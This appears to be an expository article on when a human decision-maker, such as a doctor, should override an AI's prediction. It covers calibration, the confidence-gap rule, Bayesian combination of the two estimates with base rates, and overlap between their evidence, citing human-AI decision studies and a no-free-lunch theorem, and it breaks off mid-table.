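# When a less confident human should still override a more confident AI

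## What is being compared when a person and an AI disagree?

An AI system is 90% sure that a patient is healthy. The doctor who examined the patient is 75% sure that the patient is ill, and has to decide whether to treat. Similar disagreements arise in lending, college admissions and other fields where people see a model's prediction before they decide. A person who sees the AI's recommendation and decides against it overrides the AI. The obvious rule is to override only when the person is more confident than the AI. Psychologists have tested this rule on pairs of people, and it works better than its simplicity suggests, but only under conditions that a doctor and an AI often don't meet.

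Confidence is the probability that a person or an AI assigns to its own answer being correct. The two percentages above belong to different answers, but both can be converted to a probability of illness, which is 10% for the AI and 75% for the doctor. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) uses the same conversion in a formal model of such decisions. In this model, the AI computes its probability from a set of recorded features, *x*. The person sees *x* and may also see further features, *v*, that the AI does not. The two estimates can therefore both be reasonable, because the AI's 10% is based on *x* alone, while the doctor's 75% is based on *x*, *v* and the doctor's interpretation of them.

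### Where the numbers come from

Many medical AI systems are classifiers, programs that assign a case to one of a fixed set of labels. A classifier learns from past cases with known outcomes. For a new case, it computes a score for each label, and a standard last step converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The classifier chooses the label with the largest number and uses that number as its confidence. Information about the patient that was not in the inputs does not affect the scores.

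*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. One is to read off the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer, and another is to sample many answers and measure how far they agree. Most deployed models do not expose the word probabilities, so users often just ask for a number. The model generates that number as text, such as "Confidence: 80%", and *ConfTuner* (2025) points out that developers do not explicitly train language models to produce it.

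A model's stated confidence can still carry information. Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer Google, at chosen points in the text. They found that the model assesses its answer just after completing it, before it reaches the request for a rating, and draws on that stored assessment later. The assessment accounted for differences in stated confidence that the word probabilities did not explain. Given a random pair of Gemma's answers, one right and one wrong, the right one has the higher stated confidence about 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Smaller models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites measurements on models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. When simply asked for a percentage, these models gave a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether they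 were right or wrong. A "90%" from such a model is almost no help in deciding which of its answers to trust.

People produce their figure differently again. On the self-consistency model, a theory by the psychologist Asher Koriat, a person facing two options draws a handful of cues from memory or from the case, takes the option that most of them favour, and feels surer the more they agree. Litvinova, Kurvers and colleagues (2022), in *How experts' own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement*, write the model's confidence as

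C = 1 − √(p(1 − p)),

where *p* is the share of sampled cues that favour the chosen option. If six of seven cues agree, C is about 0.65; if only four of seven do, it is about 0.50. A second look at the same case draws a fresh sample. Litvinova and colleagues analysed data on 102 radiologists who read the same mammograms twice, three to nine months apart. The typical radiologist changed about one diagnosis in five, and the changes fell mostly on cases where confidence had been low.

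Those radiologists rated their confidence on a five-point scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident". Comparing such a rating with an AI's score requires converting it into a probability first. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) also raises the possibility that seeing an AI's confidence shifts a person's own. If so, comparing the two partly compares the AI's confidence with itself. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez avoid this by defining the person's confidence as their confidence before seeing the AI's.

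### Calibration and the confidence-gap rule

Confidence figures are useful for comparing a person with an AI only if they match how often each is right. The usual standard is calibration, which means that among all answers given with confidence *p*, a share *p* is correct. An AI is calibrated at 90% if 90 of every 100 answers it gives with that confidence are correct, and a doctor is calibrated at 75% if she is right about 75 of every 100 patients for whom she states that figure. Because calibration describes a whole set of answers, it can't be used to identify which ten of the AI's 100 answers are wrong. Good calibration over all patients can also hide poor calibration in some group of them.

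When a person and an AI disagree, someone applying the confidence-gap rule takes both reported confidence levels at face value and follows whichever party reports the higher one. In the opening case, that means sending the patient home.

There is a good argument for following whichever party is more confident. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right. If both are calibrated and about equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the two answers are about equally common to begin with, the more confident party is more likely to be right. This rule can even be more accurate than either party alone, because it relies on each party for the cases it finds easy. Always following the more accurate party would lose the cases where the other does better.

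Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) generalize the confidence-gap rule in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* In their model, it is best to multiply each party's confidence by a weight and follow the larger product. The weight reflects how well that party's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If the two are equally good at this, the weights are equal and the rule reduces to following whoever is more confident. Otherwise, comparing raw percentages gives the parties the wrong weights. The preprint leaves the full derivations to an extended version, so the result is provisional.

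### Koriat's test of the rule

Experiments on the rule began with pairs of people. In *Optimally interacting minds*, Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues (2010) had pairs judge faint visual targets and discuss their disagreements. When both members were about equally good at seeing the targets, the pair did better than either member alone, apparently because they could tell each other how sure they were. In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) asked whether the discussion was necessary for this benefit.

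In Koriat's first study, students at the University of Haifa saw two brief displays of striped patches on each of 256 trials and judged which display contained a patch that stood out. After each choice they rated their confidence from 50% (a guess) to 100%. Koriat rescaled the ratings so that every person had the same average and spread, which removes the advantage of people who are always sure of themselves. He then matched 38 students by accuracy into 19 virtual pairs, whose members never met, and took the more confident member's answer on each trial. Those answers were right 69.9% of the time, against 67.8% for the better member of the pair. The gain appeared in 18 of the 19 pairs, and again when other students judged which of two European countries was larger or had more people.

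Koriat then used material chosen to include many items that most people get wrong. Participants compared the lengths of two irregular lines, or the areas of two shapes.

| Task | Better member of the pair | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual target | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Area of countries | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Population of countries | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
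| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On the misleading items, the more confident answer was right 19.9% of the time across both tasks, compared with 26.6% for the better member of the pair and 25.2% for the weaker one. Picking the *less* confident answer would have been the best policy. In a supplementary analysis, Koriat found 21 misleading items on which the people who were wrong were more confident than the people who were right, and only 3 on which the people who were right were more confident.

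The self-consistency model explains the reversal. In this model, a person's confidence depends on how much their cues agree, and people draw their cues from much the same pool. Suppose each of seven cues has a 60% chance of pointing to the wrong answer. All seven will point to the wrong answer in about 2.8% of samples and to the right answer in about 0.16%, so among people who feel completely sure, about seventeen are wrong for every one who is right. Koriat gives the example of naming the capital of Australia. When one person picks Sydney and the other Canberra, the surer of the two is more likely to be wrong.

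The rule can still be useful. In the line and shape tasks, it gained about 3.4 percentage points over the better member on ordinary items and lost about 6.7 on misleading ones, so by a rough calculation it improves accuracy overall as long as fewer than a third of the items are misleading. Koriat says that someone who cannot tell the two kinds apart will usually do well to follow it. Litvinova and colleagues tested the rule on two conflicting diagnoses by the same expert. It clearly beat choosing between the two at random, and the harm they had predicted on misleading cases did not clearly appear. They also recommend the rule, but only when no more predictive cue is available.

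### Three questions inside one comparison

Comparing a person's confidence with an AI's conflates three things: which of them is more accurate on average, which is surer about this case, and which has evidence that the other lacks.

Koriat largely removed differences in average accuracy by matching the members of each pair. Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues (2014), in *Does interaction matter?*, tested the rule on 29 unmatched pairs. They measured each person's sensitivity, meaning how finely he could detect differences in contrast, and divided the weaker member's figure by the stronger's. The rule beat the stronger member when this ratio was above about 0.6 and did worse than him when it was lower. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2016), in *Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments*, found the same dependence among doctors diagnosing breast and skin cancer. According to the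 Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*, their data covered more than 20,000 diagnoses by more than 140 doctors, and picking the most confident doctor beat the best one only when the doctors were similarly accurate. If either the person or the AI is far more accurate than the other, letting the less accurate one decide whenever it is more confident can cause more errors than it prevents.

A person's or an AI's greater confidence in a case matters only if their confidence rises and falls with their accuracy, and whether it does can vary even within one profession. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, general practitioners who were more confident were also more often right when they worked from written cases, but their confidence had no relation to their accuracy when actors played the patients. In an experiment in *Who Should I Trust* (2023),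 showing people the AI's confidence led them to agree with the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Their accuracy, 72%, was no better than that of people working alone. The experimenters then tried designs based on estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right on the case at hand, and people who used these designs followed the AI's wrong advice less often.

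Koriat's and Bang's experiments provide little information about evidence that only one party holds, because both members of each pair saw the same displays. A doctor and an AI usually do not see the same evidence. If the patient mentions a symptom that is missing from the record, the AI's 90% confidence will not change. The doctor's 75% may then rest on stronger evidence, depending on how rare the illness is and how much more common the symptom is in patients who have the illness. But the two percentages could be the same if the doctor's confidence rested mostly on the scan that the AI had already analysed, in which case the doctor's opinion would add little.

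### A right override can turn out badly

Saying that the doctor should override the AI means that overriding gives the better expected result, given what she could know at the time. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define the best policy in the same way, as the one with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good each combination of decision and true condition would be. Suppose that all the doctor's evidence, including the AI's prediction, supports a 60% probability of illness. If a missed illness is at least as bad as a needless treatment, she should override the AI and treat. About 40 out of 100 such patients will turn out to be healthy, but overriding the AI was still the right decision for each of them.

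The harm from each possible mistake can matter more than the disagreement. If missing the illness is nineteen times as bad as ordering a needless test, testing is the better choice whenever the probability of illness is above 5%. The AI's own estimate of 10% would then justify the test, even if the doctor can't show that the AI is wrong.

An override can be correct in one case even when the person would do better overall by following the AI. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) describes a case much like the opening example, in which the patient had cancer and the AI called the case benign with a confidence of 94. Participants working alone had an average confidence of 63, and 86% of them were right, compared with 46% of those who had the AI's help. Anyone who overrode the AI there made the correct diagnosis. But the AI was right on twelve of the study's other fourteen cases. On one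 benign case, 6% of the unaided participants were right, with an average confidence of 71, while the AI was right with a confidence of 100. Over all fifteen cases, people working alone were right about 53% of the time, people with the AI's help about 67%, and the AI 80%. A participant with no evidence beyond what the AI had, and no way of recognising the cancer case as an exception, would have done better to follow the AI every time.

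## How can the less confident party hold the stronger evidence?

Confidence in an answer depends on both how common that answer is and how strongly the evidence in the case supports it. When one answer is much more common than the other, an AI or a person can be very confident in it on weak evidence.

Suppose that 20% of the patients who come to the doctor with this complaint have the illness (the base rate). The AI's 10% estimate comes from the patient's record. The doctor has found a sign at the bedside that is not in the record, and she has not yet looked at the AI's estimate.

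### Odds and likelihood ratios

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A 20% probability of illness means odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. A new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the patient is ill divided by its probability if the patient is healthy.

Say the sign appears in 60% of ill patients and 5% of healthy ones, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 12. The doctor starts from odds of 1 to 4, multiplies by 12 and gets 3 to 1, a 75% probability of illness.

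The AI's 10% probability of illness is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9. The 20% base rate alone gives odds of 1 to 4, so the record favours health by a factor of only 2.25, while the sign favours illness by a factor of 12. Most of the AI's 90% confidence comes from the base rate, since a program that called every patient healthy would be right 80% of the time.

Statisticians often take the logarithm of the odds, which turns the multiplication into addition. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes log-odds as units of the strength of evidence. In natural logarithms, the sign adds 2.48 to the log-odds of illness and the record subtracts 0.81.

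### The combined judgment

Suppose the record and the sign are independent given the truth, meaning that the sign is equally common among ill patients whatever their records contain, and the same holds among healthy patients. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives the rule for this case, which is to add the logarithms of the likelihood ratios, or equivalently to multiply the ratios. The odds of illness become 1/4 × 4/9 × 12 = 4/3, a probability of 57%.

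The doctor can get the same result from the two estimates and the base rate. Her odds and the AI's odds each include the base rate once, so multiplying them counts it twice, and she has to divide by it. In logarithms:

combined log-odds = AI's log-odds + doctor's log-odds − base rate's log-odds

With her numbers, this is −2.20 + 1.10 + 1.39 = 0.29, which is again odds of 4 to 3.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 patients to whom a calibrated AI gives a 10% probability of illness, 100 are ill and 900 are healthy. The sign appears in 60 of the ill patients and 45 of the healthy ones, so 60 of the 105 patients with the sign are ill. If a missed illness and a needless treatment are equally bad, the doctor should override the AI, even though she was 75% confident and the AI was 90% confident. This assumes that the AI's 10% is accurate for patients like hers.

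Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, derive the same formula and show how much the subtraction matters. In their example, the base rate is 80% and two experts each give a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, which is odds of 8 to 1. Multiplying the experts' odds gives 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. Dividing that by the base rate's odds of 4 to 1 gives 16 to 1, or 94.1%.

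### When the confidence-gap rule is exactly right

At a base rate of 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the last term of the formula disappears. When the doctor and the AI disagree, one of the remaining terms is positive and the other is negative. Their sum has the same sign as the term that is larger in size, which is the more confident party's. So with a 50% base rate and independent evidence, the confidence-gap rule always picks the more probable answer. If half of the doctor's patients had been ill, her 75% confidence that the patient was ill and the AI's 90% confidence that the patient was not would have combined to a 25% probability of illness, and she should have followed the AI.

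At other base rates, the more confident party needs a large enough lead for its answer to be the more likely one. The AI's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and the doctor's are 3 to 1, so the AI leads by a factor of three. But the base rate already favoured the AI's answer by a factor of four, which is more than the AI's lead, so illness is more likely than health. Health would be more likely only if the AI were more than about 92% sure of it.

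The same arithmetic can favour a less confident AI. Suppose the doctor is 70% sure that a patient is healthy and the AI is 60% sure that the patient is ill. If the base rate of illness is 20%, combining their estimates gives a 72% probability of illness. The doctor's evidence also pointed towards illness, since it raised her estimate from 20% to 30%.

With a rare disease, both parties can be confident of the same wrong answer. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, describe a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of ill people and 1% of healthy ones. After one flag, the probability of disease is 6.5%, so each, judging alone, should be more than 93% sure the person is healthy. If both flag the same person on independent evidence, the probability of disease is 83.1%.

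Someone who doesn't know the base rate can't do this calculation. Chen and colleagues look for the safest substitute when the evidence is independent. Their rule multiplies both log-odds by 0.585 and adds them. Its worst-case squared error, compared with an ideal forecaster who knows everything relevant, is about 0.026, while averaging the two probabilities has a worst-case error of 0.0625. In the doctor's case, the rule gives a 34% probability of illness. Because it weights both estimates equally and leaves out the base rate, its answer always falls on the more confident party's side of 50%. It therefore makes the same choice between two answers as the confidence-gap rule, although its more moderate probability can be useful when one mistake is worse than the other.

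### When the record already reflects the sign

The doctor's 57% depends on the record and the sign being independent given the truth. Suppose instead that the sign often accompanies an abnormal blood result, and that the record includes this result. The AI's 10% then already includes an increase for the blood result, so it reflects part of the evidence the sign provides, which is called the information overlap.

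The doctor can account for overlap between the sign and the record by multiplying the AI's odds by the sign's likelihood ratio *among patients with the same AI estimate*. If the record already reflects half of the sign's weight on the log scale, the multiplier falls from 12 to the square root of 12, about 3.5. The odds become 0.38 to 1, a probability of 28%. The multiplier would be about 3.5 if, among 1,000 patients with an AI estimate of 10%, the sign appeared in 52 of the 100 ill patients and 135 of the 900 healthy ones.

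A doctor who misses the overlap will still arrive at 57%, because she counts the shared half of the sign twice, once through the AI's estimate and once through her own. If the two mistakes are equally bad, overriding is right only when the record reflects less than about 12% of the sign's log-weight.

She would rarely know this share exactly. Chen and colleagues also consider someone who knows nothing at all about how two sources depend on each other. In the worst case, no method of combining their probabilities beats ignoring both and always answering 50%. A doctor is seldom that ignorant, because she can often check whether a finding or something closely related to it is in the record. (The kinds of evidence that a record leaves out are a separate matter.)

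### Unequal costs

So far, the doctor has treated whenever illness was more likely than not. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule of treating when the odds of illness exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If missing the illness is four times as bad as treating a healthy patient, she should treat when the probability of illness is above 20% (odds of 1 to 4).

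The AI's 10% is below this threshold, so she would send the patient home based on the record alone. The 28% estimate, which allows for overlap, is above the threshold, so she should treat the patient. She would be overriding the AI's recommendation while agreeing that the patient is probably healthy.

Because a miss is worse than a needless treatment, her decision is also less sensitive to overlap. Treatment is right unless the record already reflects more than about two-thirds of the sign's log-weight. If the treatment were dangerous and a needless one were four times as bad as a miss, the threshold for treating would be 80%, so even the 57% probability from fully independent evidence would not justify an override.

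### Confidence before and after seeing the AI's answer

The formula needs the doctor's estimate from before she saw the AI's. Suppose she sees the AI's 10%, combines it correctly with the sign, and now puts the probability of illness at 57%. If someone then enters 57% into the formula as her own estimate, alongside the AI's 10%, the result is 37%. This counts the record's evidence twice and, if the two possible errors are equally bad, changes the decision from treating to not treating. If she has combined the evidence well, 57% is already the combined judgment, and she should act on it without comparing it with the AI's estimate again.

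People's confidence moves towards the AI's. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the average gap between participants' confidence and the AI's fell from 7.9 points for their first decisions to 3.0 points for their final ones. In 19% of cases, participants changed their answer to match the AI's. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who relied more on AI advice when writing plans also gained more confidence in both the AI and themselves.

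A person's stated confidence is hard to interpret if they give it after seeing the AI's answer. A doctor who says 57% may have weighed the AI's estimate correctly, or she may have ignored it and had weaker evidence of her own. A record of her confidence before she saw the answer would distinguish the two.

### A model of information overlap

Amin and colleagues study how overlap affects decisions on average. They measure what an AI adds by its marginal value of information, which is how much its output would reduce a person's expected loss if the person combined it perfectly with what they already know. This can differ greatly from the AI's value on its own. An AI that summarises the same X-ray an expert has just read may be accurate and still add almost nothing. In the rare-disease example, neither flag alone justifies treatment, so each has almost no value without the other.

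For common measures of error, such as squared error, Amin and colleagues prove that

benefit of AI help = marginal value of information − cost of using it badly.

AI help makes decisions worse when people lose more by combining the AI's output with their own evidence incorrectly than they gain from the information it adds. A person who combined everything correctly could not be worse off for seeing the AI's output.

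To find out when each term is larger, they treat all the evidence about a question as many small cues. The person and the AI each have some of these cues, and they may share some. Their overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the *AI's* cues that the person also has. It can differ greatly from the share of the person's cues that the AI has. If an AI uses 100 cues, a doctor uses 20, and they share 10, then λ is 10%, but the AI's estimate already reflects half of the doctor's evidence.

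This difference affects whose confidence should count for more. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, works out the best weights for yes-or-no questions with a 50% base rate. Its formulas imply that each party's log-odds should be weighted in proportion to the share of its cues that the other lacks. In the example, this share is 90% for the AI and 50% for the doctor, so the AI's log-odds should count 1.8 times as much. If the two have equally many cues, the weights are equal, and the confidence-gap rule still picks the better answer despite the overlap. If the doctor has every cue the AI uses and some others, the AI's weight is zero, and she should keep her own answer however confident the AI is. Seeing the same scan doesn't guarantee that she has all the AI's cues, since she may miss patterns that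 the AI picks up.

Amin and colleagues then suppose that the person doesn't use these weights. Instead she treats the AI's evidence as independent of her own even when they share cues, an error that economists call correlation neglect. In this model she estimates a quantity, such as the severity of an illness, and her loss is her squared error. Each source has a precision, which is higher when the source is less noisy and grows with its number of cues. If T is the total precision of the AI's evidence, the person's evidence and the background knowledge, and *a* is the AI's precision, her expected error is

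1/T + 2λa/T².

The first term is the error she would have if the evidence were independent, and the second is the error that overlap adds. Even a weak AI helps her when λ is below one half, but above one half a weak AI makes her less accurate, because it mostly repeats what she already knows and she counts it twice.

The formulas give the ranges below when the background knowledge is as precise as the person's own evidence. A precision of 1 means the AI's evidence is as precise as the person's.

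| Share of the AI's cues the person already has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | AI precision below 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Amin and colleagues call these three regimes impairment, complementarity and automation. They use "augmentation" for any case where the person does better with AI help than alone, even if the AI would do better still without her. The harm from impairment can be small. At 67% overlap, a weak AI raises the person's expected error by about 2% at most.

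### The claim that automation wins

In every row of the table, the AI alone is best once it is precise enough. Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is eventually unavoidable if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. The person still has cues that the AI lacks, but her double counting adds more error than those cues remove.

This conclusion holds only if people never learn to allow for the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would always do at least as well as the AI alone. With training, or an interface that separated what the AI adds from what the person already knows, the AI would have to be more precise before automation became the better choice.

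It also depends on λ staying above zero as AI improves. Amin and colleagues argue that λ stays roughly constant if each new AI draws more cues at random from the same accessible pool, because shared and unshared cues then arrive in fixed proportions. They accept that new sensors or changes in what doctors pay attention to would alter λ.

For the AI alone to be best, it must also be more precise than the person. The model includes some cues that the AI can never access, such as certain physical observations made in real time, so the AI's precision stops rising once it has used all the cues it can access. A doctor whose own evidence is more informative than everything the AI can access would therefore never become unnecessary, even if she kept double counting.

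The claim is also about average error. It compares the AI with a person who makes the same mistake in every case, so it doesn't follow that she should ignore a sign with a likelihood ratio of 12 when she knows the record doesn't reflect it.

### Whether people double-count

The best evidence of double counting among experts comes from a study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predicted probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, measured by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced specialists. The clinical history improved the radiologists' average performance, but the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and worsened them when it was uncertain.

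The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. In the model that best described their behaviour, they gave the AI too little weight and treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues show that giving the AI too little weight could not, on its own, have made its help harmful, but wrongly assuming independence can.

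Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found behaviour that fits this account less well. Their 377 participants estimated the probability that a person in a photograph was over 21, saw an AI's recommendation and could then revise the estimate. This produced 60,252 pairs of estimates. Kovach and colleagues compared the kind of model that Agarwal and colleagues used with two others in which people move part of the way towards a belief that agrees with the recommendation. Both alternatives predicted the average revisions better, even after Kovach and colleagues dropped the assumption that people neglect dependence.

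On average, participants who already gave "over 21" a probability of about 62% or more hardly changed their estimate when the AI agreed with them. Someone who treated the AI's agreement as independent confirmation would have become more confident. Only 47% of participants individually met the test for this pattern. The AI in this experiment gave only a verbal recommendation, such as "More likely Over 21", so participants had less information than the radiologists, who saw probabilities.

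Kong and colleagues add trust to the model as a number that multiplies the weight the person gives the AI's evidence. Low trust partly protects against double counting. If a person ignores overlap, a weak AI harms them once λ is above 50% with full trust, but only once λ is above 75% with half trust.

They estimated trust and overlap from ChatBench. In that study, online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. In the 2,199 cases they analysed, help from the AI raised accuracy from 61.2% to 82.4%. GPT-4o alone would have been right 88.4% of the time, while the workers it assisted were right 85.1% of the time. With Llama, the difference between the AI alone and the assisted workers was too small to be reliable.

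Double counting could not explain much of the lost accuracy. The estimated λ was only about 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, and the data ruled out the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely. The larger problem was that workers trusted the AI too little, giving its evidence about a quarter of the weight it deserved. This figure may exaggerate their mistake, because Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence by how often the model got each question right over up to 50 attempts, a rate the workers never saw.

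Kong and colleagues also simulated a rule that settled each disagreement using the worker's initial confidence and the AI's success rate on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in about 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and would have raised their accuracy by 2.6 percentage points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the workers. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the workers having read Llama's answers, which let them judge its reasoning.

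## Does good calibration make the comparison safe?

The doctor's 57% depended on the AI's 10% being accurate for patients like hers. Calibration does not guarantee this, because doctors disagree with the AI about only some of the patients it gives 10%, and its errors may fall mostly among those patients. Doctors consider an override only when they disagree with the AI, so its accuracy in those cases is what matters.

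### An example with 45 patients

Here is a constructed example. The question is whether a patient is healthy, and each party gives its probability that the answer is yes.

| Patients | AI's probability of "yes" | Doctor's probability of "yes" | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | yes |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | no |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | no |

The AI and the doctor are both perfectly calibrated. The AI gives 40 patients a 0.9 probability of being healthy, and 36 of them are. It gives the other five a 0.2 probability, and one of them is healthy. The doctor's counts are the same. Working alone, each is right about 40 of the 45 patients.

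They disagree about eight of the 45 patients. Each time, one party is 90% sure the patient is healthy and the other is 80% sure the patient is ill. The confidence-gap rule picks "healthy" all eight times and is wrong each time, so it gets 36 patients right, fewer than either party alone. Following the less confident party gets 44 right.

This happens because the doctor recognises four of the eight ill patients and the AI recognises the other four. They both raise the same single false alarm, so an alarm from just one of them is always correct, although each party's alarms are right only 80% of the time overall. The AI's 90% is an average over 40 patients. It is right about all 36 on whom the doctor agrees and wrong about all four on whom she disagrees.

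Calibration limits how often the AI can be wrong when the doctor disagrees with it, but the limit is weakest when disagreements are rare. Out of 100 patients for whom a calibrated AI is 90% confident, it is wrong about ten. If the doctor disagrees about ten or fewer of the 100, the AI could be wrong about all of them. If she disagrees about 20, the AI must be right about at least half of those, and if she disagrees about 50, it must be right about at least 80%.

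The base rate is not the cause this time, although most of the 45 patients are healthy and the formula that corrects for the base rate would give the right answer in all eight disagreements. Suppose the example also included 45 more patients with "healthy" and "ill" swapped throughout. The base rate would then be 50%, and both parties would still be calibrated. The confidence-gap rule would get 72 of the 90 patients right, against 80 for either party alone. The formula would do no better, because at a 50% base rate it always picks the same answer as the rule. In each disagreement it would give the wrong answer a probability of 69%. The formula assumes that the two parties' evidence is independent given the truth, so that among ill patients the doctor would be equally likely to give 0.2 whatever the AI gave. Here she gives 0.2 to every ill patient to whom the AI gives 0.9, but to only four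 of the 45 ill patients overall.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Other rules have the same weakness. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules that turn the probabilities of two or more perfectly calibrated parties into a yes or a no. They call a rule reliable if, in every possible setting, it is right at least as often as the *least* accurate party. They prove that a reliable rule must always follow the same party, except when another party is completely certain. When the favoured party is at exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the most confident party are all unreliable. For each, there is some setting in which it is right less often than every party.

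The proof uses a rule's own choices to build a setting in which it fails. Take the confidence-gap rule. When the AI gives 0.9 and the doctor gives 0.2, the rule answers yes. Now imagine 41 patients:

- Four are ill, and the AI gives them 0.9 while the doctor gives them 0.2.
- Another 36 are healthy. The AI can't tell them apart from the four ill patients, so it gives all 40 a probability of 0.9. The doctor can, and she is certain that the 36 are healthy.
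- The last patient is also healthy. The doctor can't tell this one apart from the four ill patients, so she gives all five 0.2. The AI is certain that the patient is healthy.

The doctor and the AI are both calibrated. Of the first 41 patients, the doctor is right about 40 and the AI about 37. The rule selects the AI's answer for the four ill patients, so it is also right about 37. In another 41 patients with the two roles swapped, the AI is right about 40, and the doctor and the rule are each right about 37. Over all 82 patients, the doctor and the AI are each right 77 times and the rule 74 times.

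Peng and colleagues do the same for any rule that does not always follow the same party. Such a rule must differ from the doctor at some pair of probabilities and from the AI at another. For each pair, they construct a setting that contains cases where the rule's answer is wrong. They then add cases with the opposite correct answer, which one party confuses with the first cases and the other recognises, in the numbers that calibration requires. The rule does no better than either party in both settings, and it does worse than the doctor in one and worse than the AI in the other. Mixing the two settings keeps both parties calibrated and makes the rule worse than both.

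Complete certainty is an exception because a calibrated party that gives a probability of 100% is never wrong, so it has no errors that could be concentrated in the disagreements. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest that one party make every decision and the other step in only to correct obvious mistakes. If the party stepping in were only 95% confident, there would be no guarantee, since the 5% of cases it gets wrong could include every case in which it steps in.

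Few parties can meet this standard. A classifier whose outputs are positive numbers that add up to one can get close to 100% confidence but never reach it. A person can feel certain, but past results can't prove that her certainty is calibrated. Even after 300 correct answers in a row, her error rate could still plausibly be about 1%.

### What the theorem does not show

Peng and colleagues prove that every such rule has a bad setting, but they don't show that bad settings are common. Their theorem is compatible with Koriat's finding that pairs gained from the confidence-gap rule on ordinary items.

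The possible damage is also limited, because a rule that always picks one of two parties' answers can be wrong only when at least one of them is wrong. In the 45-patient example, each party makes five errors, so no such rule can make more than ten, and the confidence-gap rule makes nine. If the doctor and the AI were each wrong 1% of the time, the rule would be wrong at most 2% of the time.

The theorem covers rules that use only the probabilities. Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of additional knowledge that make it possible to combine them successfully. One is knowing that the parties' judgments are independent, as Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem on the accuracy of majority votes assumes. Nobody can generally ensure this for a person and an algorithm. The other is a record of both parties' answers on past cases, together with the correct answers. In the 45-patient example, such a record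 would show that patients given 0.9 by the AI and 0.2 by the doctor turn out to be ill. Systems that learn when to hand a case to a person depend on such records.

Unlike a fixed rule, a doctor may also know why she disagrees. If her 0.2 comes from a sign that she knows is missing from the record, she can use that fact, and the theorem doesn't apply to her.

The result also holds only when accuracy is measured by counting right and wrong answers. Under squared error, averaging the two probabilities never does worse than the less accurate party. In the eight disagreements, the average is 0.55, so someone acting on it would answer yes and be wrong each time. Yet over all 45 patients, the mean squared error is 0.076 for the averaged probability and 0.098 for either party alone. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their theorem extends to questions with more than two answers.

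### When higher confidence should lead to less trust

A doctor could learn from experience what to do for each combination of her own confidence and the AI's, instead of using a fixed formula. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez ask how well she could do if her policy meets a modest consistency requirement, which they call being monotone. For example, if she treats a patient when she and the AI are both 70% confident that the treatment will help, she would also treat the patient if both were 80% confident.

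They prove that in some settings every monotone policy performs worse than the best policy, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence rises with the true probability. Their smallest example has three levels of confidence for each party and six equally common combinations. The table adds illustrative numbers to this example. Each cell gives the true probability that treatment will help, and a dash marks a combination that never occurs.

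| | AI is 40% confident | AI is 50% confident | AI is 80% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor is 20% confident | 20% | – | – |
| Doctor is 50% confident | 20% | 80% | – |
| Doctor is 60% confident | 80% | 20% | 80% |

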